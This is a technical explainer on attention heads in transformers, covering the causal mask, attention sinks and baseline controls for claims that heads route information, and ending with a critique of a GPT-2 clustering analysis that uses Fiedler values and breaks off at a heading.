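# Controls and baselines for claims that attention heads route information in transformers

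## What does it mean to say that an attention head routes information?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. In each layer, a multilayer perceptron processes each token's vector separately. Only attention lets the vector at one position influence the vector at another. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token, a head takes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can read and writes the result back to that token's vector. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 144 heads, and Llama-3-8B has 1,024.

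Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, often say that a head "routes" information from some tokens to others. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021), which gave the field much of its vocabulary for heads, describes moving information as the fundamental thing heads do. In the literal sense, every head moves information, even one with random weights, because that is what its arithmetic does. A routing claim must also assert that a head has learned to move particular information from particular tokens to others, and that the model uses that information. Much of the evidence people offer doesn't establish this, and the arithmetic shows why.

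### One head, written out

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the formula that follows. Token $i$ enters the layer as a vector $x_i$. The head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the arrangement to a memory searched by content, where the query is the request, the keys are addresses to match against it, and the values are what the memory holds.

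The head scores how much token $i$ reads from token $j$ by dividing the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in the query vector. Without the division, dot products of vectors with many entries grow large and training stalls. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1.

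One restriction applies first. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so no position may read from the text that comes after it. The causal mask enforces this by setting every score for a later token to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into zero. With the mask in place, the weights are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i,$$

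and the head adds to token $i$ the vector

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The last matrix, $W_O$, is the output projection. It converts the short averaged vector back to full length.

Suppose the third token of a text has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for the first, second and third tokens. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The fourth token gets a weight of zero regardless of its key. Stacking these rows for every token gives the attention pattern, a square matrix with a row for each reading token, a column for each token read, and zeros above the diagonal. Its first row is always a 1 followed by zeros, in trained and random models alike, because the first token can only read itself.

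Vaswani and colleagues wrote the output projection as one large matrix that acts on the concatenated results of all the heads in a layer. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the results. Heads in a layer therefore contribute independently, so "remove this head" has a definite meaning. But removing a head is easy to get wrong in code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows that zeroing a head-sized slice after the projection, where the heads have already mixed, removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

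### Where the head reads and what it copies

Substituting the definitions back into the formula shows that a head has two separable parts. The score for a pair of tokens is, up to scaling, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, so the query and key matrices determine where the head reads. What arrives from token $j$ is $A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$, so once the weight $A_{ij}$ is fixed, the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues call these parts the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. They justify treating them separately with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. In the models they studied, which had no multilayer perceptrons, the rest of the computation is then a linear function of the tokens.

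An attention pattern is evidence only about the query-key part of the head. A token can receive 90% of a head's attention and still contribute almost nothing if its value vector is tiny. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues often plot value-weighted patterns, which scale each attention weight by the size of the corresponding value vector.

The attention pattern also doesn't show why the head attends where it does. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) criticize their own earlier work at Anthropic for this omission. Their diagrams of a model's computation could show that it produced a name because a head had attended to that name, but this explains little when the question is why the head attended to that token rather than another.

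### Three kinds of head

The simplest well-known type is the previous-token head, which reads from the token just before the current one. When plotted, its attention pattern is a bright line one step below the diagonal. The standard example is head 4.11 of GPT-2 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero). Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, reports a previous-token score of 0.99 out of 1 for this head.

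Copying the previous token is useful because later heads, such as induction heads, use the copy. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Kamath and colleagues traced a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" in one sentence and stops partway through the next, just after a second "Aunt", and the model supplies "Sally". In outline, the mechanism has three steps.

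1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" reads from "Aunt" and adds to the vector at "Sally" the information that the preceding token was "Aunt".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Aunt". That query matches keys that contain "preceded by Aunt", and the key at "Sally" is the one that does. The weight goes there.
3. The output-value part copies the identity of "Sally" to the final position, and the model's prediction moves towards that word.

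The second step depends on the first because an attention score depends only on the two vectors involved, and the vector at "Sally" contains no information about its neighbour until another head writes it there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads and gain little from more context. With an altered architecture that let each key blend in the key of the token before it, one-layer models did acquire the missing ability. For each of GPT-2's five induction heads, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks head 4.11 first among the heads that write into its keys.

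Real cases are more complicated than the outline. The heads in the Aunt Sally example also match on "this is a name" and "this is the name of an aunt or uncle". When Kamath and colleagues deleted the second from the keys at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and produced generic names for aunts.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws a large share of attention whatever its content. Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is a good match. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt almost 80% of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token. It also examines a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the first token, whose value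 vector is the smallest of all, so it adds almost nothing.

On most text, most heads are idle and attend mainly to a sink token. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) compared the attention patterns of every head in GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models with nine geometric templates, using 20 Wikipedia passages. The sink template fit best for 69% of head-passage pairs in GPT-2, 67% in the smaller Qwen model and 80% in the larger one.

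The same head can act as a sink on one text and an induction head on another. GPT-2's heads 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1 are induction heads, yet Li found that they put 79% to 97% of their attention on the first token in ordinary text. When Li gave the model random sequences repeated twice, these heads' attention to the positions that induction predicts rose to between 84% and 93% on the second copy. Li divides heads into a "routing minority" and a "sink majority", which is useful, but which heads belong to each group depends on the input.

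### Five claims inside one sentence

"This head is a router" can mean any of the following, in rising order of strength.

1. The head's attention pattern has a certain shape.
2. Training produced that shape.
3. Where the head reads depends on the input.
4. The model's behaviour depends on the head.
5. The head carries the content that the researcher names.

A later claim can be true of a head even when an earlier one is false. For example, the third claim is false of a perfect previous-token head, because it attends one token back in every text, but the fourth and fifth may still be true of it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but evidence for an earlier claim is often presented as though it established a later one.

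The natural way to challenge the first claim is to test the head on more text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from one line break to an earlier one, which earlier work had therefore described as measuring line width. On a broad sample of text, the head also links the pieces of long words and the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". The original description was accurate for the prompts it was based on, but badly incomplete as an account of the head.

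A shape can be real without being a product of training, so the second claim fails if the measurement gives the same result with random weights, or with only the mask and no weights. *Part 1*, the opening post of a 2026 LessWrong series on whether tokens form clusters inside transformers, suspended a result about attention routing in GPT-2 because of this possibility. A head can pass this test without being a router. Sinks, for example, are also a product of training, and Barbero and colleagues argue that they are useful because they limit how much tokens blend into one another.

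The direct test of the third claim is to replace the head's attention pattern with a fixed one and leave everything else running. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) does this during training, fixing the attention weights while the value vectors still vary with the text. If the model performs as well as before, the head's pattern did not need to depend on the input. The result can depend on which text is used. GPT-2's induction heads attend to the first token when the text has no repetition, so a test using only such text could wrongly suggest that their patterns never depend on the input.

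Ablation tests the fourth claim by removing or replacing the head's output and measuring what changes in the model's behaviour. It counts against the claim if nothing changes, or if removing an unrelated head does equal damage. Olsson and colleagues regarded ablations as by far their strongest evidence that induction heads drive learning from context, but they had ablations only for small models and relied mainly on correlation for large ones. A null result is not conclusive, because a head can do a job without being indispensable to it. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on a surprisingly large number of heads to change Haiku's answers, and suspected that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over its work. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

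The fifth claim is the one people usually have in mind, and it is the hardest to establish. Damage from an ablation shows that something in the head's output mattered, but not what. The name of the attended token doesn't reveal the content either. Luger and colleagues describe a head that, in a passage about a trip to Zambia, attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a", and the later head was responding to that information. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

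One can test a claim about the content a head moves by inserting the head's output from one prompt into another. If the answer does not follow the inserted output, the claim is refuted. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) states in its title that a head can pass several weaker tests and fail this transfer test. Intervening on the attention pattern can also help. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) redirected the attention of what they call "router heads" and changed which position the model reported.

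### Controls and null models

Suppose someone with a cold drinks a herbal tea every evening and is well within a week. Most colds clear up within a week anyway, so the recovery is no evidence that the herb worked. A fair comparison would need a control, such as a group of people with similar colds who drank plain hot water. Both groups would have the same rest, warmth and time to recover, and would differ only in the herb.

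Controls for attention heads follow the same logic. Many are null models, which keep chosen features of the original and randomise the rest to show what those features produce alone. Five comparisons are common.

- A mask-only baseline is the value a measurement takes when every token attends equally to all the tokens the mask allows.
- A row-permutation null is a copy of a real attention pattern in which each row's weights are shuffled among the positions the mask allows, so that each row stays as sharp or as flat as it was while its targets become arbitrary.
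- An untrained control is the same architecture with freshly drawn weights, run through the same measurement.
- A shuffled-weight control is a trained model with its weight entries permuted, or redrawn with matched statistics, so that their sizes survive and their arrangement does not.
- A matched-head control is a set of other heads from the same model, similar to the candidates in layer or some other property, and it shows how much damage an ablation does when the heads are nothing special.

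A control cannot test a property that it keeps fixed. Li scored GPT-2's head 4.11, a well-known previous-token head, with a number that reflects how far repeated application of its attention pattern can amplify differences between tokens. The head scored 9.6 and its row-permuted copy scored 9.1. The scores are close because the number depends mostly on how sharp the rows are, and shuffling doesn't change sharpness. Yet the real head puts nearly all of each token's attention on the token before it, while the copy scatters that attention over arbitrary earlier positions. The close scores show that the number is poor evidence of routing, but they don't cast doubt on 4.11 being a previous-token head.

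## How much of an attention pattern does the causal mask produce by itself?

The mask-only baseline describes a head whose scores are the same for every pair of tokens. The first token attends only to itself, with weight 1. The second attends to the first two tokens with weight 1/2 each, and in general token $i$ attends to each of the first $i$ tokens with weight $1/i$.

The head selects nothing, yet its attention is far from even. In a text of 8 tokens there are 8 rows, each summing to 1. The first token receives something from every row, so its share of all the attention is

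$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac18\right) = \frac{2.718}{8} = 0.34 .$$

The last token receives attention only from itself, which is 1/8 of one row out of eight, or 1.6% of the total. From first to last, the tokens' shares are 34%, 21%, 15%, 11%, 8%, 5%, 3% and 2%. Averaged by column, this head's attention would look like a preference for the start of the text.

The first token's share depends heavily on length. With $n$ tokens it is $(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n)/n$, or 4.2% for 128 tokens and 0.75% for 1,000. Both are five to seven times an even share, but far below the roughly 80% that the first token receives in Llama 3.1 405B. The mask also can't account for previous-token heads such as GPT-2's 4.11, because a head that weights all visible tokens equally gives the preceding token an average weight of only 0.035 over 128 tokens.

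Entropy is easier to misread. It measures how widely a row spreads its weight, and researchers often take low entropy as a sign that a head is selective. For a row with weights $p_j$ it is $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, in units called nats, and a row that spreads its weight equally over $k$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln k$. Without a mask, every row of a 128-token pattern could spread over all 128 tokens, for an entropy of $\ln 128 = 4.85$. With the mask, row $i$ can reach only $\ln i$, and the average over all rows is

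$$\frac{\ln 1 + \ln 2 + \dots + \ln 128}{128} = \frac{\ln(128!)}{128} = \frac{496.4}{128} = 3.88 .$$

An entropy of 3.88 nats corresponds to an even spread over about 48 tokens. Comparing it with 4.85 would wrongly suggest that the head had narrowed 128 candidates to 48. The gap between the two entropies approaches 1 nat as texts get longer. Dividing each row's entropy by its own maximum, $\ln i$, removes the problem, because the head with no preferences then scores exactly 1 in every row after the first. Measures that treat the pattern as a graph, such as the Fiedler value, need a baseline for the same reason.

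Untrained heads come close to this idealised head. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, explain that initial weights are small, so the products of queries and keys are all near zero and the softmax turns them into nearly equal attention weights. Many current models also use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows that the rotation makes no difference on average before training, because a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction whether or not it has been rotated.

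### Position information from averaging

The mask also affects the vectors that a head outputs. Suppose the vectors entering the layer have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as random vectors with many entries roughly are. The head with no preferences gives token $i$ the average of the first $i$ vectors. For an earlier token $i$ and a later token $k$, the cosine similarity of the two averages is $\sqrt{i/k}$. Token 8's average has a similarity of 0.94 to token 7's, 0.71 to token 4's and 0.35 to token 1's. Neighbouring tokens have similar averages because those averages include almost the same vectors.

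Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy found this effect in real networks (*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, 2025). Most transformers receive explicit information about word order, called positional encodings. They left these out of a six-layer model with 10.6 million parameters and trained it on four tasks that depend on order: adding three-digit numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding where a digit first occurs, and identifying how a sequence was rearranged. They used 20,000 training examples for each task and repeated the training with five random seeds.

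Their adjacency score takes each token in turn, compares pairs of tokens up to that point, and gives the fraction of pairs in which the nearer token has the more similar vector. Vectors with no positional order score about 0.5. In untrained models, the token embeddings (the vectors before any attention) scored 0.47–0.49. The score rose to 0.97–0.99 after one causal layer and stayed at 0.99 or above in every later layer. Training lowered the score to 0.80–0.95 after the first layer and 0.76–0.85 after the sixth, perhaps because later layers use their vectors for other things.

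Two comparisons link the effect to near-uniform causal averaging. Models without a causal mask did not show the pattern, whether trained or untrained. The pattern also disappeared in causal models whose initial weights were ten times larger than usual, where the first-layer score was 0.55. Larger weights presumably make attention sharper, so neighbouring tokens no longer average over the same set of tokens.

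Zuo and colleagues trained small networks, known as probes, to predict a token's position in an untrained model. The probes did poorly when given the token's vector but reasonably well when given its similarity to the last token's vector, so the position information is relative. A probe that recovers position from a trained model is therefore weak evidence that some head has learned to write position into the vectors, unless it does better than the same probe on an untrained model.

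Models can also make only limited use of this information. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trained two-layer attention networks to look up the label of an item in a list, using data in which the right item was always the first or the last. Networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends. Networks with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last, which suggests that the mask is not a general substitute for positional encodings.

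### What happens when layers are stacked

In a deep model, the last token reads vectors that are already averages of earlier vectors. We can measure the mask's effect over several layers in the 8-token example by calculating how much of the last token's vector comes originally from the first token. We assume that each layer replaces every vector with the average over the tokens it can read.

1. After one layer the answer is 1/8, or 0.125.
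2. In the second layer, the last token averages eight vectors that already contain the first token in proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/8. The average of those is 0.34, the same sum as before.
3. After two layers, the first token's share of the eight vectors is 1, 0.75, 0.61, 0.52, 0.46, 0.41, 0.37 and 0.34. The third layer averages these, which gives 0.56.

Chowdhury derived an exact formula for any depth. Mathematicians call the mask-only pattern the Cesàro matrix, and if $M$ is this matrix for $n$ tokens, the first token's share of the last token's vector after $H$ layers is

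$$(M^H)_{n,1} = \sum_{m=1}^{n} (-1)^{m-1} \binom{n-1}{m-1} \frac{1}{m^H} .$$

As $H$ grows, every term except the first shrinks to zero and the share approaches 1.

The causal mask favors the first token even when attention isn't uniform. Wu and colleagues treat the mask as a directed graph in which an arrow runs from each token to every token that can attend to it. Under a causal mask, only the first token has arrows leading to all the others. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so no arrow disappears, and each layer passes along a little more of the first token. They proved that, in a network consisting only of attention layers with bounded weights, each token's context converges exponentially to the first token regardless of the text. If tokens can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, the convergence is slower but still ends at the first token. If every token can attend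 to a block of opening tokens, context converges to the tokens in that block collectively.

They also tested the effect of depth in trained networks. The training data had the right answer at random positions, so it contained no position bias to learn. At test time, they put identical items at two positions and varied which one was correct. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly. RoPE and an explicit distance penalty both shifted attention back towards recent tokens, and the penalty had a much larger effect.

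The theorem leaves out residual connections, through which a layer adds its output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. If each layer in the 8-token example keeps half of the old vector and takes half from the average, the last token's vector after three layers is 24% from the first token, 6% from the seventh and 18% from itself, so the profile is now U-shaped. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) derives the same shape in a more general theory and shows that with residual connections the collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable. Chowdhury objects that the paper takes the strength of the residual connections from trained networks, so its result can't fully separate the effects of the architecture from those of training.

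Chowdhury tested the formula on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with 2,048-token sequences, measuring how strongly a small change to each input vector would alter the last token's final vector. The ranking of positions matched the formula with a correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE barely changed the result. The trained model had the same broad U shape, but deeper, with the ratio between the most and least influential positions rising from about 100 to about 1,000.

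The U shape alone would be poor evidence of learned routing in this model, but training also added something that the mask can't explain. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents without separators, the trained model had sharp spikes of influence at the joins and the untrained model had none. These spikes are good evidence that training taught the model to treat the start of new material differently.

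### Does the mask explain attention sinks?

An attention sink on the first token looks like an extreme case of the same bias, and some researchers treat it as one. Gladia Research Group's *Attention sinks from the graph perspective*, a 2025 blog post, argues that sinks are intrinsic to causal transformers rather than a useful feature that models learn. Chowdhury likewise writes that geometry forces sinks to form before training makes use of them.

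I think these claims confuse two quantities.

The 0.56 in the example above is the first token's share of the last token's final vector. The attention weight is 0.125 in every layer, including the third. A deep untrained model can therefore depend heavily on its first token even when none of its heads has a sink.

Training runs support this. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. None had sinks at the start. Sinks developed faster and further in models trained on longer texts, and models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed essentially none, although the mask was the same. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked models with the Pythia-410M architecture during training and found that attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers. This attention stayed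 much lower in a variant that had the same mask but added a gate after the attention step.

The blog post also makes a more modest argument that this evidence doesn't contradict. The gradients that update a model during training flow back along the same paths as the information, so they too accumulate at early tokens. That could make it easy for a sink to form at the first token during training, but it doesn't explain why a model would benefit from one.

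### Why training strengthens sinks

One reason is that a softmax head cannot attend to nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task where a head is needed only at a trigger token, any softmax model that performs well must attend strongly to a sink from every other position. In the paper's experiment, the trained head put nearly all its weight on the first token everywhere except at the trigger. When the experimenters replaced softmax with ReLU, a function whose outputs can all be zero, the model performed about as well with almost no attention to the first token.

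Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing account explains why large models would need idle heads so often. Every round of averaging makes token vectors more alike, and idle heads slow this process. Lee (2025) compares it to stirring dollops of paint until they become a single colour in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that pure attention layers drive all tokens towards a common vector, and their bound on the speed is tighter when attention is more even.

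If this is right, sinks should be more common in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. The experiment on text length fits the first prediction. For the second, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the special marker that normally opens the text.

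The size comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment on text length, because the Llama models differ in several ways at once. Sinks also don't seem to be the only solution. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 152 million parameters with an extra step that rescales each head's output to a standard size. This largely suppressed sinks, and the average validation loss over four runs fell from 2.78 to 2.74, so a model with a modified architecture can do better without sinks, at least at that scale.

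### How a model recognises the first token

The mask does create an important difference between the first token and the rest. The first token keeps its own value vector intact, while every later token blends several value vectors, which partly cancel out. In the idealised case, the variance of token $i$'s average value vector is $1/i$ of the first token's. Li, Jiang and colleagues traced how Llama-2-7B uses this difference.

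1. The output projection preserves the first token's higher variance.
2. A few neurons with unusually large weights in an early multilayer perceptron respond strongly to the first token, and write huge values into a handful of its vector's entries. After normalisation, the largest entry was 263 times the average.
3. Those entries dominate the first token's key in the next layer. In many heads, the queries of nearly all tokens match that key, so the weight goes there.

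In their most direct test, they blocked a token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, so that it attended only to itself, and left the mask unchanged for all other tokens. That token immediately became a new sink. The same happened in Llama-3-8B. Increasing the variance of the token's attention output also created a sink, but just making the output larger did not.

This test shows that the mask can determine where a sink forms in a trained model. It doesn't show that the mask is sufficient to produce one, because the result relied on learned neurons and learned key and query matrices. Li, Tong and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the sink a statistical by-product "rather than a learned strategy".

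GPT-2 distinguishes its first token in another way. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and each head adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the first multilayer perceptron turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with a few very large entries. The key matrices turn that signal into a key that lines up with the query bias. Because every query includes the bias, every token gives the first position a high score.

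The test used 300 passages of 40 tokens each, covering ordinary language, mathematics and code. It measured the average attention to the first token in layers 4 to 11 of 12, counting only the second half of each passage because early tokens have few other tokens to attend to. The mask-only baseline is 0.034 over the last 20 tokens, but would be 0.107 over all 40.

| Condition | Average attention to the first token |
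|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.563 |
| First token's word embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Three random columns of each key matrix set to zero | 0.563 |
| Three columns that read the large entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| All multilayer perceptrons skipped | 0.283 |
| Query bias removed | 0.251 |
| All positional vectors removed | 0.099 |
| Transformed position signal swapped with position 28's | 0.035 |
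| Position 1's vector replaced with position 2's | 0.017 |
| Mask-only baseline (calculated) | 0.034 |

The mask alone would thus produce about 6% of the attention that GPT-2's first token receives on this measure. Swapping the transformed position signal lowers the first token's attention to almost exactly that level, even though the token still attends only to itself. The difference in variance that distinguishes the first token in Llama is therefore not enough to sustain a sink in GPT-2.

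None of GPT-2's components is essential to sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models form sinks without query biases, without positional encodings or without multilayer perceptrons. Training seems to form a sink using whatever components the architecture has, so an intervention that removes the sink from one model may not work in another.

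## Why was the claim that GPT-2's heads route tokens into clusters suspended?

In June 2026, *Part 1* tested whether GPT-2's attention heads sort tokens into groups that attend mostly among themselves. By its measure, every head did so on every prompt. The author then suspended the result because the causal mask could have produced it regardless of the weights. The suspicion was right, but neither of the author's planned controls could have fixed the measurement.

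The experiment grew out of a theory by Geshkovski and colleagues, which treats tokens as particles on a sphere. Attention pulls similar tokens together, so they quickly form clusters, which then merge slowly until every token sits at the same point. The proofs assume that the query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged, which isn't true of any trained model. The author therefore looked for clusters in trained models, using four sizes of GPT-2 as well as Google's BERT and ALBERT. BERT and ALBERT have no causal mask, so each token can attend to the whole text. ALBERT also reuses one layer's weights at every depth, which makes it the closest match to the theory. The prompts were eight passages of roughly 23 to 512 tokens, including a Wikipedia article, a letter from 1861, Python code and French prose.

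The token vectors did form clusters, but this does not show that attention follows them. If attention does follow them, tokens should attend mostly within their own cluster, and the attention pattern should split almost completely into separate blocks.

### Turning an attention pattern into one number

The Fiedler value is a standard measure in graph theory of how close a network is to splitting into disconnected parts. The author calculated it for each head in three steps.

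1. An attention pattern's rows sum to 1, but its columns don't, because some tokens receive more attention than others. Sinkhorn normalisation divides every column by its sum, then every row by its sum, and repeats. If the matrix has no zeros, this converges to a matrix $P$ whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Such a matrix is "doubly stochastic".
2. Attention has a direction, but the Fiedler value needs a network without one. Averaging $P$ with its mirror image, $W = (P + P^\top)/2$, gives each pair of tokens a single link strength.
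3. The normalised Laplacian of this network is $L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of $W$. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always 0. The second smallest is the Fiedler value.

When $P$ is exactly doubly stochastic, $D$ is the identity and the Fiedler value is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$. Suppose four tokens form two pairs, and each token splits its attention evenly within its own pair. The eigenvalues of $W$ are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the Fiedler value is 0. If each token instead splits its attention evenly among all four, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the Fiedler value is 1.

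The author averaged each head's value over layers and labelled the head "cluster" if the average was below 0.3, "mixed" from 0.3 to 0.7, and "mixing" above 0.7. The average left out layers where the token vectors had nearly collapsed to a point, since attention there is almost uniform and every head scores close to 1. If a head received the same label on every prompt, the author treated its role as a fixed property of the weights.

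The first step is to make attention doubly stochastic because, in the theory, this makes the tokens' movement a gradient flow, meaning that they always move uphill on a single energy function. This reason doesn't apply to GPT-2, which uses a causal mask. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* studies the same particle model with a causal mask and finds that it can no longer be interpreted as a gradient flow of this kind. Tokens in the masked model still gather into several clusters that last a very long time, so there is a theoretical reason to look for clusters in GPT-2, but not to make its attention doubly stochastic first.

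### Why the author suspended the result

A causal attention pattern is lower-triangular, meaning every entry above the diagonal is zero. The author suspected that balancing and symmetrising such a matrix would produce a weakly connected network regardless of what the head had learned.

Tests on models with random weights seemed to show which clusters were learned. All the heads in an untrained GPT-2 Large received the "cluster" label, with Fiedler values of about 0.000, like the trained model's. All the heads in an untrained ALBERT received the "mixing" label, with values around 0.97. Neither model had learned anything, so the author attributed the difference to the mask. Some heads in trained ALBERT had low Fiedler values, and the author concluded that those heads had learned to route tokens into clusters.

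The author planned two controls to separate the effect of GPT-2's weights from that of its causal mask, and wrote code for both. One subtracts the mask-only baseline from each head's Fiedler value. The other applies a causal mask to BERT's attention patterns to test whether heads that normally mix tokens become "cluster" heads.

### Complete normalisation erases a masked pattern

The following proof is this reference's own and appears in neither of the author's posts.

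A lower-triangular matrix with no negative entries whose rows and columns all sum to 1 must be the identity matrix. Only the diagonal entry in the first row can be non-zero, so it must be 1. The first column also sums to 1 and has no negative entries, so the rest of that column is 0. That leaves only the diagonal entry in the second row, so it must be 1 and the rest of the second column must be 0. The same argument works for each later row.

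Softmax gives every token positive weight on itself, so Sinkhorn normalisation converges even though the mask puts zeros above the diagonal. Normalising never turns a zero into a positive number, so the limit is still lower-triangular and must therefore be the identity. All the eigenvalues of the identity are 1, so the Fiedler value is 0.

Every causal head, whether it is an induction head, a previous-token head or a head with random weights, ends up as a matrix in which each token attends only to itself. The score then reflects an extreme form of clustering, with each token as its own group, but contains no information about where the head attended.

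Two tokens are enough to show the process. If the second token gives a share $a$ of its attention to the first, the pattern is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ a & 1-a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with Fiedler value } \frac{4a}{4-a^2}.$$

Each round of normalising the columns and then the rows replaces $a$ with $a/(1+2a)$, so $1/a$ grows by 2. For a head with no preferences, $a$ starts at 1/2 and becomes 1/4, then 1/6. Its Fiedler value falls from 0.53 to 0.25 to 0.17, so the first round changes it from a "mixed" head to a "cluster" head. With three tokens, the first round similarly lowers the value from 0.56 to 0.26.

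The table compares this head with one that strongly prefers the first token and one that mostly avoids it.

| Rounds of normalisation | Fiedler value, $a = 0.8$ | Fiedler value, $a = 0.5$ | Fiedler value, $a = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 | 0.533 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.254 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The three heads behave very differently, and their scores reflect this before normalisation. After ten rounds of normalisation, most of the difference between the scores is gone, and after a hundred, the scores are the same to three decimal places.

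### Why neither planned control could work

If normalisation runs to completion, the mask-only baseline and every real head's score are both 0, so subtracting the baseline gives 0 for every head, however much it has learned.

Stopping early leaves a difference to measure, but the code in *Part 1* wrongly applies the original thresholds to the baseline-subtracted score, so any head less than 0.3 above the baseline still counts as a "cluster" head. A head with no preferences matches the baseline exactly and scores 0, so it gets the label that the correction was supposed to prevent it from getting.

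This could explain why the post reports a score of 0.000 for the untrained GPT-2 Large. Untrained heads come close to the mask-only baseline, so subtracting that baseline would leave about 0.000. If 0.000 was instead the raw score after complete normalisation, any weights would have produced it. In either case, the control could not have given a different result.

The contrast with untrained ALBERT is also weaker than it looks. The code uses the subtracted value for models with a causal mask and the raw value for other models, so 0.000 and 0.97 may not be on the same scale. A head without a mask that attends equally to everything scores 1. Subtracting 1 from untrained ALBERT's 0.97 gives −0.03, and its heads would then be "cluster" heads too under the rule for GPT-2. Few of its layers can have counted towards the score anyway, because its token vectors collapsed to a point within about three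 layers.

The BERT control has the same flaw. It sets all the weights above the diagonal to zero, rescales each row to sum to 1 and then runs Sinkhorn normalisation. The masked pattern is lower-triangular, so complete normalisation turns it into the identity matrix, and every BERT head becomes a "cluster" head. That result would confirm that the mask can produce the label, which the proof already establishes, but it wouldn't show whether any GPT-2 head separates tokens more than its mask requires.

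Skipping Sinkhorn normalisation would avoid the collapse. In the two-token example, the unnormalised scores range from 0.10 to 0.95 around a mask-only value of 0.53, so subtracting that baseline would at least leave a value that depends on the head.

### How much normalisation the code performs

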